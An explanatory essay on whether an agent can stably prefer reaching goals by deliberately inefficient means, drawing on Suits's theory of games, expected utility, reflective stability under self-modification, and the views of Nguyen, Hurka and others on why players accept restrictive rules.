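# Can an agent stably value pursuing goals by deliberately inefficient means?

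## What does it mean to prefer inefficient means?

An agent prefers inefficient means when it has a goal, knows an easier or surer way to reach it, could take that way, and would rather not. For example, a climber who wants to reach a summit on foot might turn down an open seat on a helicopter that could land there within the hour. Players of games and sports regularly have such preferences, and much of the philosophical writing about them concerns games. Researchers who study artificial agents are interested in which features of an agent would last if it could inspect and rewrite itself, and a preference for inefficient means looks like something a capable agent might remove.

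### Suits's definition of a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits analysed these preferences in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue about what it is to play a game. He defines playing a game as trying to bring about a particular state of affairs using only the means that certain rules allow. The rules must exclude more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the player must accept them just because they make the activity possible. Suits also gave a shorter definition, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which he thought only roughly accurate but which Hurka and Tasioulas quote with approval in *Games and the Good*.

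The full definition has four parts, which Suits (1973) had already laid out in nearly the same words in *The Elements of Sport*. In golf, the *prelusory goal* (from the Latin *ludus*, game) is that a ball be in a hole. Anyone can describe that goal without mentioning golf and achieve it by hand. The *lusory means* are the means the rules allow, which in golf are strokes of a club from wherever the ball lies. The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways to reach the prelusory goal, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. The *lusory attitude* is the golfer's acceptance of those rules just so that there can be a round of golf.

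Winning is a further aim, the *lusory goal*, and only a player who keeps to the rules can reach it. Suits points out that shooting a boxer is an extremely effective way to put him down for a count of ten, but it does not win the match. A golfer must follow the constitutive rules to be playing golf at all, whereas neglecting a rule of skill, such as keeping an eye on the ball, only leads to bad play.

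The climber fits the pattern. Standing on the summit is the prelusory goal, legs and hands are the lusory means, the ban on helicopters is a constitutive rule, and the climber accepts the ban because she wants to climb. Hurka and Tasioulas use almost the same example. This leaves open whether such a player is inefficient at all, or only efficient at a different task.

*Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) reports that Suits called the way to a goal efficient if it uses the least of some limited resource. For example, a man who takes the long way home on a free evening uses up nothing he is short of, so he is not being inefficient and is not playing a game. If he had another task that needed the same daylight, he might be playing a game of racing the sun. On a mountain, daylight, strength and good weather are all limited, so the climber's choice is inefficient in Suits's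 sense and not merely slow.

### Preferences that look similar

Many people walk up mountains without having the climber's preference. An example in *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) suggests one way to identify them. A man is inside a labyrinth with paper walls when a friend appears overhead in a helicopter and offers him a lift. If he wants to be outside and would merely rather not damage the walls, he accepts. If he wants to get out by way of the labyrinth, he declines. His behavior before the offer may be the same in both cases, so to tell which preference he has, one has to know what he would do if the easy way were open.

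Preferring inefficient means is different from being lazy or half-hearted. Laziness is an unwillingness to spend effort, and the climber volunteers for more of it. She also takes the climb seriously. She may train for a year and choose the best line up the face, climbing as efficiently as the ban on helicopters allows. As Suits remarks, nobody thinks that a golfer is playing golf only to the extent that the swing is sloppy.

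Acting inefficiently out of incompetence or necessity doesn't count as preferring inefficient means either. Someone who walks because he has never heard of the helicopter, or wrongly thinks walking is quicker, changes his plan once he knows better. Hurka and Tasioulas describe a farmer who harvests a field by hand only because he cannot afford the mechanical harvester he would much rather use. He has no lusory attitude, since he regrets the restriction. On some mountains, preference and necessity are hard to separate in practice. The blog Educated Guesswork notes that a helicopter can only just reach the top of Everest and has, as far as its author knows, done so exactly once, so most people who climb Everest have never had the option of flying to the top.

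Other people decline the efficient means because of its drawbacks. They may walk instead of flying because the flight is expensive, it frightens them, or they need the exercise. Once they take everything into account, flying is no longer the efficient choice, and there is nothing odd about walking. Suits gives the example of decapitation, which is a decisive cure for toothache but which most people find good reason to avoid. Moral scruples can be treated the same way here. A walker who refuses to fly for fear of disturbing nesting birds has a reason unrelated to the climb itself, and would presumably accept a silent aircraft.

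Self-binding is the idea closest to the climber's preference and the easiest to confuse with it, because both involve an agent deliberately restricting itself. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would lure him to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, lists passion, changes of preference, and time-inconsistency (when the plan that looks best today will not look best when it is time to carry it out) as things people guard against this way. They do so by removing options, making them more expensive or slower to get, or keeping themselves ignorant of them. Verbeek (2007) reports the core of Elster's formal definition, that an agent commits herself when she acts now so that her later options are a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had.

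Ulysses uses the rope to survive the Sirens, and he wouldn't need it if he could trust himself near them. The climber's choice to walk doesn't depend on self-distrust, so she has no need to limit her options and can leave the helicopter waiting on the glacier. According to Verbeek, Elster holds that an agent prefers one thing to another if and only if she picks it when offered both. On this view, nobody can choose against a preference, which is why Ulysses has to rely on the rope. By the same standard, a climber who walks when she could take the helicopter shows that she prefers walking.

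A person can both prefer an inefficient means and bind herself to it. For example, a climber who prefers to walk but expects to weaken high on the mountain may send the helicopter home from base camp. This self-binding protects a preference she already has.

### Expected utility and self-modification

The usual standard of efficient choice under uncertainty is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. A maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

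The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer takes it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. For a climber who maximizes, the sizes determine how much of her chance of reaching the top she will give up in order to go on foot. Maximizing doesn't limit what she may care about, since most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference, whatever the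 preference is for.

Some agents are also capable of self-modification, which means changing their own goals or how they choose. An agent judges such a change by the goals it has beforehand. Yudkowsky (2016) gives the standard example in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Gandhi does not want to kill anyone, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. One can imagine a similar pill for the climber, which would make her just as happy to fly as to climb.

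Two terms describe how an agent might respond to such offers. Both refer to the agent's successor, which is either the agent that results from self-modification or one that the agent builds to carry on its work. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it is willing to approve a successor that chooses in the same way it does. A climber who would gladly stay as she is, and would just as gladly take the pill, is reflectively consistent, and so is an agent that settles for any good enough plan. An agent is *reflectively stable* if it is willing to approve only successors that choose in the same way it does. The standard example is a machine that wants only paperclips and so, in ordinary circumstances, will build only machines that want paperclips too.

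Even the weaker condition can fail. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) mentions causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action would cause. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an extra thousand dollars on the table. A causal agent takes the thousand when it has to choose, but before the prediction it would, if it could, turn itself into an agent that leaves the thousand.

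Demski and colleagues add two qualifications. First, whether an agent would leave itself unchanged depends on which modifications are available. The climber might refuse the pill but accept a small loosening of her rule that let her fly as far as a high camp. Second, they doubt that a desirable property will generally persist in isolation, because the argument that it persists relies on other facts about the agent, which must persist too. We therefore can't tell whether a preference for the hard way is stable without knowing how it depends on the rest of the agent.

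### Where the restriction can sit

The inefficient means may be part of the goal. On this reading, a climber who declines a helicopter wants to have walked to the summit, not just to be there. Her utility function ranks whole histories, including how each result came about, so a summit reached by air counts for little. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, holds that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including who does the choosing, and that a suitably general account of maximizing can accommodate this. The climber can therefore be a maximizer who takes her best option when she declines the helicopter.

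The restriction may instead be part of the agent's decision rule. A climber might value being on the summit and not care how she gets there, but consider only footpaths, or accept the first plan that gives her a fair chance. She passes over the helicopter because of how she chooses a plan, not because of anything she values. Some AI researchers have proposed decision rules roughly like this in the hope of *mild optimization*, in which a system pursues its goal well enough without pushing towards the extreme.

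Or the restriction may come with an attitude that the climber takes up for a while. She might not care about the summit on Thursday, adopt both the aim of reaching it and the ban on flying on Saturday, and drop both by Sunday night. The model here is Suits's lusory attitude, although his definition doesn't require the attitude to be short-lived, and how long it lasts depends on the player. In his 1967 paper, Suits describes George, a golfer so devoted to the game that his wife and six children are destitute, and insists that George is still playing a game.

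These climbers all look the same to an observer, but they may respond quite differently to being able to modify themselves, so one has to assess stability separately for each. If the restriction is in the goal, stability depends on whether an agent that can edit its values would keep that part. If it is in the decision rule, stability depends on whether an agent that wants to reach summits would keep a rule that makes it reach fewer of them. If the restriction comes from a temporary attitude, the agent returns to its ordinary values between climbs. Stability then depends on whether those values would lead it to climb again, and whether the attitude would hold when the agent is halfway up and can see the helicopter.

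"Stable" is also ambiguous, because a preference can be tested in more than one way. The pill tests whether an agent that can rewrite itself would choose to, judging by its present values. Reflection tests whether the preference survives when someone keeps asking the agent for its reasons. In the 1973 essay, Suits imagines Smith, who is travelling from A to C for a concert and cannot understand why Jones, who is also going to C, supports a rule against taking the quick road through B. Jones is in a race, and eventually says that he likes that sort of thing, much as Smith likes concerts. An agent that refuses every pill shows only that, judging by its current values, it prefers to keep them. After enough of Smith's questions, it might still find that it no longer cares about avoiding B.

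Outside pressure can also change an agent that has neither chosen to change nor reconsidered its values. A sponsor may pay a climber for each summit reached, or rivals may start flying to the top. Training that rewards an artificial agent for reaching its goal by any route may gradually remove its restriction on means, whether or not the agent would have agreed to that. However, pressure from better technology need not favor easier means. According to Educated Guesswork, mountaineering and rock climbing both began with far fewer arbitrary rules than they have now, and climbers added the rest over time.

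## Is a game player inefficient, or only pursuing a different goal?

A golfer who stands four hundred yards from a hole and hits a ball towards it with a stick seems to have a goal and a poor way of reaching it. But perhaps her goal is to hole the ball with a club from four hundred yards away, and then nothing beats a club. If that is the right way to describe her, she doesn't prefer inefficient means at all, and there is no such preference to be stable or unstable. In steps, the argument goes like this:

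1. A means is inefficient only if some other available means would serve the same goal better.
2. The golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole with a club from a distance, and not merely to have it there.
3. Nobody can get a ball into a hole with a club without using a club.
4. So no available means would serve her goal better, and the club is not inefficient.

Jones, the racer who supports the rule against the quick road through B, defends himself in this way. In the extract from *The Grasshopper* in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, he tells Smith that being at C is only a subordinate goal. His overriding goal is "to get from A to C without going through B", which he can't achieve by going through B.

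### Suits's objection to his own idea

Suits raised this argument himself in his 1967 paper, while he was still building his definition. He starts by contrasting games with work, or "technical activity", in which a rational worker looks for the most efficient available means to a goal. He then considers whether games are activities in which people deliberately choose inefficient means, as runners do when they go round a track instead of crossing the infield to the finish line.

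Poker is a difficult case for the idea that game players deliberately use inefficient means. A player wins at poker by gaining money through means the rules permit. If another player repays him a hundred-dollar debt during the evening, or he hits someone on the head and takes their money, he is richer but hasn't won. Among the permitted means, he looks for the best. For example, the rules of draw poker let him keep an ace along with a pair or throw the ace away, and one of these is usually the better play. A good poker player therefore seems to be doing a job as competently as possible with a restricted set of tools.

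Golf looks like a better example, since nobody who only wanted a ball in a hole would walk away from the hole and pick up a club. Suits replies that the end of golf is to get the ball into the holes in the fewest strokes, and a stroke is a swing of a golf club. Placing the ball by hand does not achieve that end, so it cannot be a more efficient means to it. He then gives up the idea that choosing inefficient means is what makes something a game.

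Suits then considers another idea, that in games the rules are inseparable from the end. Someone who lies about his golf score may receive the trophy, but he has not won the game. To find out whether this is special to games, Suits imagines Professor Snooze asleep under a shrub on campus. A passer-by notices that the shrub is a man-eating plant about to eat Snooze, and runs across the grass to save him despite a sign that reads KEEP OFF THE GRASS. The passer-by has two separate ends, saving Snooze and obeying the rule, and saving Snooze matters more to him.

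Now suppose his only goal is to save Snooze while keeping off the grass. He runs along the permitted paths to the Athletic Building, signs out a vaulting pole to prod Snooze awake, and returns just as Snooze disappears into the plant. If he had saved Snooze by crossing the grass, he would have had to refuse the faculty's congratulations because, by his own aim, the rescue didn't count. This does look like a game, but Suits suspects that it looks like one only because a lawn matters so little compared with a life.

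So he changes the example. Professor Threat is approaching the sleeping Snooze to murder him. The rescuer has a loaded pistol but is strongly committed to a rule against killing, so he runs to wrest away Threat's weapon instead, and arrives too late. His goal has the same form as before, to save Snooze without breaking a rule, but nobody would call this a game. Anyone with a scruple can include it in the description of their goal. The redescription argument therefore applies to the rescuer as well as to the golfer, and can't explain what is peculiar about the golfer.

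Suits distinguishes games by the player's refusal of useful means, not by whether people hold the rules of games less firmly than moral rules. He imagines a racing driver who runs over a child because swerving off the track would disqualify him. The driver is repugnant, but he is certainly racing. A high jumper who won't jump because the bar stands at the edge of a precipice shows only that high-jumping isn't the overriding interest of his life. High-jumping is a game because jumpers refuse to use a ladder or a catapult.

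In the last version of the story, Threat is again approaching. The rescuer does not think any rule forbids killing him, but still decides to use only non-lethal means, even though he may need the pistol to save Snooze. Suits says this rescuer is playing a game. He and the man of principle may make exactly the same movements, with the same compound end, and differ only in why they accept the restriction. The man of principle accepts it for a reason outside the activity, while the player accepts it to make that kind of activity possible.

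A restriction that looks arbitrary can therefore have a purpose, and people can choose it well or badly. Golf would be dull if players had a self-propelled ball that homed in on the hole, because they would score a hole in one every time. A race would no longer be a game if its rules kept the runners on the track but put the finish line where they could cross it only by leaving the track.

### An end distinct from winning

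The original difficulty remains. If a chess player's end is to win, and breaking a rule means that she doesn't win, then the rules do not keep her from any means she could have used. Suits answers that she also has another end, which is to bring about a position in which, under the rules of chess, the opponent's king is immobilized. She could reach such a position by sliding a knight along a diagonal. That would be cheating, but it is physically possible, so the rules do keep her from a means she could have used.

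Suits distinguishes three ends in every game: a state of affairs, such as having taken tricks in bridge; winning; and the activity of trying to win. A cheat at bridge can seek tricks without seeking to win, but anyone who seeks to win must also seek tricks, and anyone who seeks to play must seek both. Suits later called the state of affairs the prelusory goal and winning the lusory goal.

The redescription argument goes wrong because the golfer has two goals. She wants to hole the ball with a club (the lusory goal), and as part of that she wants to get it into the hole (the prelusory goal). The club is necessary for the lusory goal but a poor means to the prelusory one.

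This answer does concede to the argument that the golfer, though she aims at having the ball in the hole, does not value it for its own sake, any more than Jones values being at C. A traveler who badly wanted to be at C and took the slow road for no reason would be making a mistake he could correct. Jones is not making that mistake, so the inefficiency of his route gives him no reason to change it.

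### Do the player's aims conflict?

Some philosophers have suspected that a player's aims don't fit together. In a 1966 address to the Aristotelian Society, Aurel Kolnai claimed that games contain a genuine "paradoxy", in passages that *Games are not cooperative* quotes at length. In chess, his example, two people must first agree, as friendly partners, to play, so that each can then try to defeat the other. They play in full agreement for their shared pleasure, while each aims only to foil the other's purpose. Kolnai called this an "odd volitional posture".

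Suits (1969) replied in *Games and Paradox* that Kolnai had not shown a paradox, even in the loosest sense of the word. A player's intentions would really conflict if he aimed both to obey the rules to play the game and to break them to get the prize money. Suits called this the Paradox of the Schizophrenic Cheater and said that it is not part of ordinary play. Chess players intend to conflict with each other, but neither needs to have conflicting intentions.

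*Games are not cooperative* sides with Kolnai, arguing that during play the less efficient means is also the most efficient one, since the rules allow no other. But the chapter's own standard for a paradox is that something and its denial hold at once, as they seem to in the sentence "This sentence is false", and the golfer's case does not meet it. A club can be a poor way to get a ball into a hole and also the best way to do so under the rules of golf, because these are different goals. Suits therefore has the stronger argument. This matters for whether a player's preference can last, because an agent with conflicting intentions would have a standing reason to drop one of them, and the ordinary golfer has no such reason.

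### The long way home

Suits defined efficiency as the least use of a limited resource to answer a counterexample in *The Grasshopper*. As Erspamer and Ridge tell it, a disciple named Skepticus objects that a man who chooses the long way home would count as playing a game, when he is only taking a walk. The man's goal is to be home, and he follows a rule against the shorter route just so that he can take the longer one. He therefore seems to meet every condition in Suits's definition of game playing.

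The Grasshopper, the hero of the dialogue, replies that the man need not be short of anything the longer route uses up. Skepticus can't defend the objection by saying that everybody's time is limited. Time counts as a resource only if the agent treats it as a resource for reaching some goal, and it counts as limited only if it restricts which or how many goals the agent can have.

Efficiency in this sense depends on what else the agent wants, so someone who knows only the man's route and his destination can't tell whether he is being inefficient.

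Erspamer and Ridge argue that this definition makes trouble for Suits elsewhere in the book. He imagines a Utopia without scarcity of any kind, and says that playing games would be the only worthwhile activity left in it. But if games need inefficiency and inefficiency needs scarcity, nobody in Utopia can play. Suits had a possible reply, since he wrote in a posthumously published sequel that games are "scarcity generators". There is no shortage of playing cards in the world, but a card game limits its players to fifty-two. The full argument takes account of this:

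1. By Suits's definition, to play a game one must adopt a rule that imposes inefficiency.
2. By his definition of Utopia, the only scarcity there is the kind that games generate.
3. Inefficiency is always relative to a goal, which in a game is either the prelusory or the lusory goal.
4. Relative to the prelusory goal, nothing in Utopia is scarce. A golfer there could have a supercomputer move the ball into the hole instantly, by telepathy, and has unlimited resources for getting it there in any other way.
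5. Relative to the lusory goal, there is no forbidden alternative. Someone who breaks the rules does not win, so the rules can't be keeping anyone from a more efficient way of winning.
6. So no rule can impose inefficiency in Utopia, and nobody there can play a game.

Rules that make something scarce don't necessarily make a player inefficient. In poker, aces are scarce even for a player who owns spares, because the rules won't let him use them. But the spares wouldn't help him win, because someone who slips them into his hand is no longer playing poker.

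The fifth step repeats the redescription argument. Suits answered that argument in 1967 by appealing to an end distinct from winning, and his answer works as long as something needed for that end is limited. The fifth step is aimed at Suits's claim about Utopia. It doesn't show that actual golfers are efficient, because they have limited energy and daylight.

"Inefficient" may not be quite the right word for what the golfer prefers. If her resources grew until carrying the ball, hitting it and moving it by telepathy all used up nothing she could run short of, she would at some point stop being inefficient by Suits's definition, even though she would still refuse the same means. Erspamer and Ridge recommend an amendment by Hurka that relies on difficulty instead of inefficiency. The question of whether her preference lasts is simpler if we identify the preference by the means she refuses,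 since those stay the same whether or not anything is scarce.

### Results and histories

Decision theorists can express the difference between the two goals by what a utility function depends on. Let *h* be a complete history, which includes everything that happens from start to finish, including the agent's actions, and let *s* be the state of the world at the end. A utility function over end results has the form U(*h*) = *u*(*s*), so any two histories that end in the same state receive the same number. A utility function over histories can give them different numbers. Sen allows for preferences about the process of choice, and these require a utility function over histories.

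Suppose the golfer can get the ball into the hole by hand with probability 0.99, or with a club in at most four strokes with probability 0.6. Give holing it with the club a value of 1 and failing a value of 0. If she cares only about where the ball ends up, holing it by hand is also worth 1, and she should use her hand because 0.99 is more than 0.6. If she values histories, a ball holed by hand may be worth some smaller amount *k*. Using her hand then has an expected utility of 0.99*k* and using the club has 0.6, so she should use the club whenever *k* is below 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61.

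A purist, for whom *k* is 0, prefers the club as long as she has any chance of succeeding with it. A golfer for whom *k* is 0.5 also plays the club here, because its expected utility is 0.6, against 0.495 for picking up the ball. If a storm cut her chance with the club to 0.4, she would pick up the ball. Both golfers maximize expected utility. The purist gives up 39 percentage points of probability, which is a loss if she is scored by end results but not by her own utility function.

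A fuller description of the end result cannot easily replace the history, as the liar with the golf trophy shows. He and an honest champion could each stand in the same clubhouse holding the trophy, with his name on the board, and a snapshot of the room might not show which of them won. If the end state also included an accurate record of every stroke, it would contain the history, and a utility function over such states would in effect be a utility function over histories.

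### Does "efficient" still rule anything out?

If a goal can include how an outcome comes about, any behavior can be made to look efficient. Rohin Shah shows how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any agent, let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behavior would score less, so the agent perfectly maximizes U.

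The recipe works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and a golfer who slices every ball into the pond. If the golfer counts as efficient because she maximizes a function that rewards those shots, then calling the purist efficient tells us nothing about the purist.

The usual test for incoherent preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but leave it back where it started with less money. An essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, explains why this test doesn't work on an agent that cares about what happens along the way as well as where it ends up. If an airline sells someone a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home, it hasn't necessarily pumped her for money, since she may have wanted to visit Paris. The twitching robot might likewise value the twitching itself.

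In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper identifies the point at which calling someone efficient no longer tells us anything. Piper's example is Reginald, who wants to sabotage a bureaucracy by arguing eloquently for more paperwork. He knows he would argue better if he rehearsed, but rehearsing bores him, so he relies on his wits. An "efficiency expert" insists that Reginald is still efficient, because relying on his wits is an efficient way to avoid boredom. Piper then asks by what means Reginald efficiently achieves the end of relying on his wits, and the expert can only answer that he does it by relying on them.

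The expert confuses two relations between an action and an end. The end can be a separate effect of the action, which the action may achieve well or badly, or it can be only another description of the action, in which case every action is an "efficient means" to it. Getting the ball into the hole is a separate effect of a stroke, so a stroke can miss, while using a club is another description of the stroke. The lusory goal of golf combines the two. It is therefore empty to say that a club is efficient for holing a ball with a club, but one club or one line across the green can still be more efficient than another. A golfer can follow every rule and still fail, whereas the twitching robot can't fail at the goal that Shah's recipe assigns to it, because the recipe defines that goal as whatever the robot does.

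A goal that includes means can also let us predict some choices from others. Suppose a golfer plays the club when her chance of success with it is 0.6, but picks up the ball when that chance drops to 0.4. Carrying the ball by hand succeeds 99 times in 100 in both cases. Her *k* must then lie between about 0.40 and 0.61. So if her chances were 0.2 with the club and 0.9 by hand, she would pick up the ball, and if she didn't, this description of her would be wrong. Someone could still keep the description by saying that the value of a carried ball varies with the odds, or with the day of the week. With enough such exceptions, it would become Shah's recipe, and we could not use it to predict any choice in advance. Shah makes the related point that a utility function an agent explicitly represents has to be fairly simple, and that an agent maximizing one would usually behave in a goal-directed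 way.

### Which offers the agent refuses

The plainest predictions are about which help the purist will accept. She will decline a bystander's offer to drop the ball into the hole, just as the man who wants to get out by way of the labyrinth declines an easier way out. But she will accept a lesson or a better legal club, because the rules allow both and she has no objection to help or to playing well. Someone who wanted to be as inefficient as possible would turn down the lesson too.

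In the extract from Broadview Press, Smith asks Jones to sign a petition against the ban on going through B, and Jones refuses. His refusal suggests that he wants the ban, because a traveler who put up with it only because he had to would have signed.

Refusals alone do not show whether a restriction is part of an agent's goal or its decision rule, since a climber of either kind declines the helicopter. To tell them apart, one would have to give them the result without asking. Suppose a friend flies each climber to the top while she sleeps. The climber whose restriction is in her decision rule values only being at the top, so she wakes up with what she wanted. The climber who values having walked up has a reason to go back down and start again.

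## What is valued: the win, the struggle or the inefficiency?

A golfer doesn't value having a ball in a hole for its own sake, so she must have another reason to get it there with clubs. She may want to win under the rules. She may want the struggle, and care about winning only as long as the struggle requires it. Or she may simply like doing things inefficiently. Golfers with these different motives could usually play alike, but they would accept different substitutes for the game. The one who likes inefficiency also has trouble stating what she wants.

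### The win under the rules

In the paper by Hurka and Tasioulas, Hurka argues that success in a good game is valuable in itself because it is difficult. Tying a shoelace achieves a goal, but people call it an achievement only when a disability makes it hard. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. Hurka thinks these differences depend largely on how hard the goal is to reach.

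He supports this with a simple model. Suppose a golfer achieves one main goal by achieving two intermediate goals, and each of those by achieving two smaller ones. Every goal she achieves without relying on luck counts for one unit, plus one more for each goal she achieved as a means to it. The four smallest goals then count for 1 each, the two intermediate goals for 3 each and the main goal for 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would total only 7. By this count the rules of golf add value, because a player who carries the ball to the hole has hardly any smaller goals to achieve along the way.

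In this model, failing at the end removes the main goal's 7 units of value and leaves only 10. Hurka accepts that result. If two baseball teams play equally well in a World Series and one wins, he thinks the winners' play was better in itself. So although he describes the value of games as one of process, not product, someone who valued games as he does would still need to succeed.

An obstacle doesn't always make a game difficult. In rock, paper, scissors, the rules forbid players to wait and see what their opponent throws, which makes winning harder than it would otherwise be, but still not hard. Hurka therefore limits his claim to good games, which are difficult but not so difficult that nobody can win.

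Hurka then adds a second value. Many philosophers have held that if something is good, it is also good to love it for the property that makes it good. If another person's happiness is good, for example, then so is being pleased by it. Likewise, a golfer who chooses golf because it is hard does something good for the right reason. This requires a slightly different attitude from the one in Suits's definition, where the player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. In 1907 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall defined sport as overcoming difficulties just for the sake of overcoming them, which implies that the player accepts the rules because they make the game harder.

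Hurka thinks Suits is right about what it takes to play a game. A professional who keeps every rule of golf only to earn money is obviously playing golf. But that professional misses the second value, which is only available to players who accept the rules at least partly because they make the game difficult.

Hurka's theory is about what is good, and most golfers have never considered it, but an agent could still have the preference it describes, which is to succeed at difficult things through skill. Such an agent might choose its activities badly. In *Defending Games*, Nguyen repeats Tasioulas's objection that Hurka's view implies people should take up very hard and very boring games, such as counting all the blades of grass on a lawn. Hurka has a partial answer, because he allows that achievements that consist of repeating the same step may have little value.

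Nguyen's evidence from climbing is harder to answer. Guidebooks grade each boulder problem for difficulty, from V0 for beginners to V16 for a handful of the best climbers in the world. They also rate its quality separately, usually from zero to four stars, by how interesting and elegant the movement is. Some easy climbs have four stars and some hard ones have none, and many climbers who visit a distant area look for climbs with high star ratings. Nguyen finds the same pattern in board games, citing a critic who gave one railway-investment game 9.5 out of 10 and gave 3.5 to another that was about as difficult.

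Hurka (2022) replies that Nguyen overrates the aesthetic side of games, and notes that Nguyen himself says that in most games striving is desirable only when the challenge is of the right difficulty. The star ratings show that climbers want something besides difficulty, but they may want difficulty too. For example, a visitor may well choose the four-star climbs at the upper limit of her ability.

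### The struggle

In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a different account of what players want, distinguishing two motives for playing. In *achievement play*, a person plays because she values winning, either for its own sake or for what it brings, such as money or honor. In *striving play*, she temporarily takes up the aim of winning because she values the struggle. Someone who runs a marathon for her health is a striving player, because she gets the health benefit even if she finishes last. The same person can have both motives at once.

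Nguyen's example is racquetball, which he took up with his spouse for health and enjoyment. If the two are evenly matched and a professional offers free lessons to him alone, an achievement player in his position should accept. Nguyen thinks it would be quite reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would make the games lopsided and spoil them. He would be passing up a chance to win more often, even though he tries as hard as he can to win during each game.

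He calls the aim of winning a *disposable end* in such cases. Suppose some friends open a new board game and learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. They didn't care about green tokens before, but during the game they work hard to collect them and plot to steal them. Afterwards they put the tokens away and stop caring about them. An achievement player still cares about winning games at that point, while a striving player gives up that aim too.

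People ordinarily choose means for the sake of ends, but a striving player chooses an end for the sake of the means. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Nguyen says he doesn't care about being at the top of a cliff. He adopts that goal, and rules out helicopters and the easy path up the back, because the goal and the restrictions together lead him into controlled, delicate and precise movement.

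This reversal makes it difficult to pursue the struggle directly. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who was enjoying it so much that he kept giving his father cash to prolong the game. That was sensible if the boy only wanted more of the struggle. But an adult who played chess this way would throw away winning positions and worry about winning too soon as well as losing. She could never become absorbed in a desperate fight. To get the struggle she wants, she has to stop thinking about wanting it and try to win.

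Nguyen compares this to relaxing, which is hard to do while concentrating on the need to relax. He contrasts both with love. A person who loves someone only for the pleasure it brings is not really in love, even if they forget that motive. A game player's motive doesn't undermine her pursuit of the win in this way. If someone asks her afterwards, she can explain that she made the move to win, and tried to win because the fight was fun. While absorbed in the game, she loses sight of part of this explanation, but it is still true.

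He therefore describes the player as having two layers. The inner layer is devoted to winning. The player's ordinary values remain in the outer layer and can lead the player to stop the game if there is a fire alarm or a call from a friend in trouble. The ban on easy means takes effect with the inner layer, but the reason for having the ban lies in the outer one.

Some philosophers doubted that anyone could sincerely try to win without valuing the win. Nguyen answered them with the example of *stupid games*, which are fun only if the players try to win, even though the best part is failing. In Twister, people try to keep their balance in awkward positions, and the funniest moment is when they all collapse. Falling over on purpose isn't funny, because it isn't a failure. People do play and enjoy Twister in this way, so this kind of motivation is possible.

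That is a good argument that striving play exists. It doesn't show how many golfers or climbers are striving players, or what "trying to win" amounts to in the mind of someone who doesn't value winning.

### Does a striving player really care about winning?

The Twister player might only be pretending to want to win. Nguyen replies with the example of a con man who pretends to love a millionaire in order to marry and then divorce them for the money. Because the con man's real aim is the money, he would undermine his victim's sanity if that made the deception easier. A striving player has no such hidden aim guiding her moves. The Twister player puts her foot where it will keep her upright.

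A chess player really is trying to win and to avoid being checkmated, whereas children who pretend that tree stumps are bears are only pretending to try to escape. The children could escape every bear by leaving the forest, but they run towards more stumps because they want a frightening story.

A further objection draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who doubts that anyone can acquire a real desire just because it would be useful to have. He imagines a car salesman who takes a pill that makes him want moon-roofs, so he can sell them with more enthusiasm. When the salesman loses his job, his employer offers him a discount on a car with all the extras. The salesman remembers why he has the desire and doesn't buy the moon-roof. Millgram concludes that the desire was never real.

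Nguyen answers that the salesman only needed to *have* the desire, while a striving player needs to *act* on hers, because otherwise there is no game. Her reason for taking up the desire is therefore also a reason to pursue what she desires. This seems right while the game lasts. Afterwards she is much like the salesman and sees no reason to give anything up for another win, but that is what Nguyen means by calling the end disposable.

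In *Comments on Thi Nguyen's Games*, the philosopher Nick Riggle (2021) proposes something simpler than a second layer of agency. He points out that winning is a real goal that nearly everyone likes a little, and the striving player may just imagine caring about it a lot. A music student who is bored with scales might likewise imagine caring about them as much as she cares about mastering a Bach concerto, and find that she can practice. Riggle also suspects that "temporary caring" makes no sense. On a standard analysis by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, caring about something partly involves a commitment to keep wanting it, and nobody can be committed to a desire she plans to drop later that day.

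Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, thinks this kind of dispute has reached an impasse. Nguyen and a defender of the pretence theory can agree about the player's racing pulse, her moves, and her lack of any lasting interest in winning. They disagree only about how to describe these facts, and the pretence theory has the advantage that it needs one agent instead of two.

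Camp nevertheless advises Nguyen to keep treating winning as a genuine goal. She mainly objects to an assumption she thinks both sides share, that players seal the game off from the rest of their lives. In her experience, even highly engaged players monitor one another's feelings and let them affect their moves. She hates Monopoly partly because her ability to revel in ruining other people shows her something about her actual character. She says players who do become completely absorbed may have slipped into achievement play.

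An example from Adrian Currie shows how easily outside motives can enter a game. At a party, people are playing Bag On Your Head, in which they stumble about with paper bags on their heads and try to pull off one another's. A rich guest who dislikes the silliness offers a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the next round. The players become serious and stop having fun.

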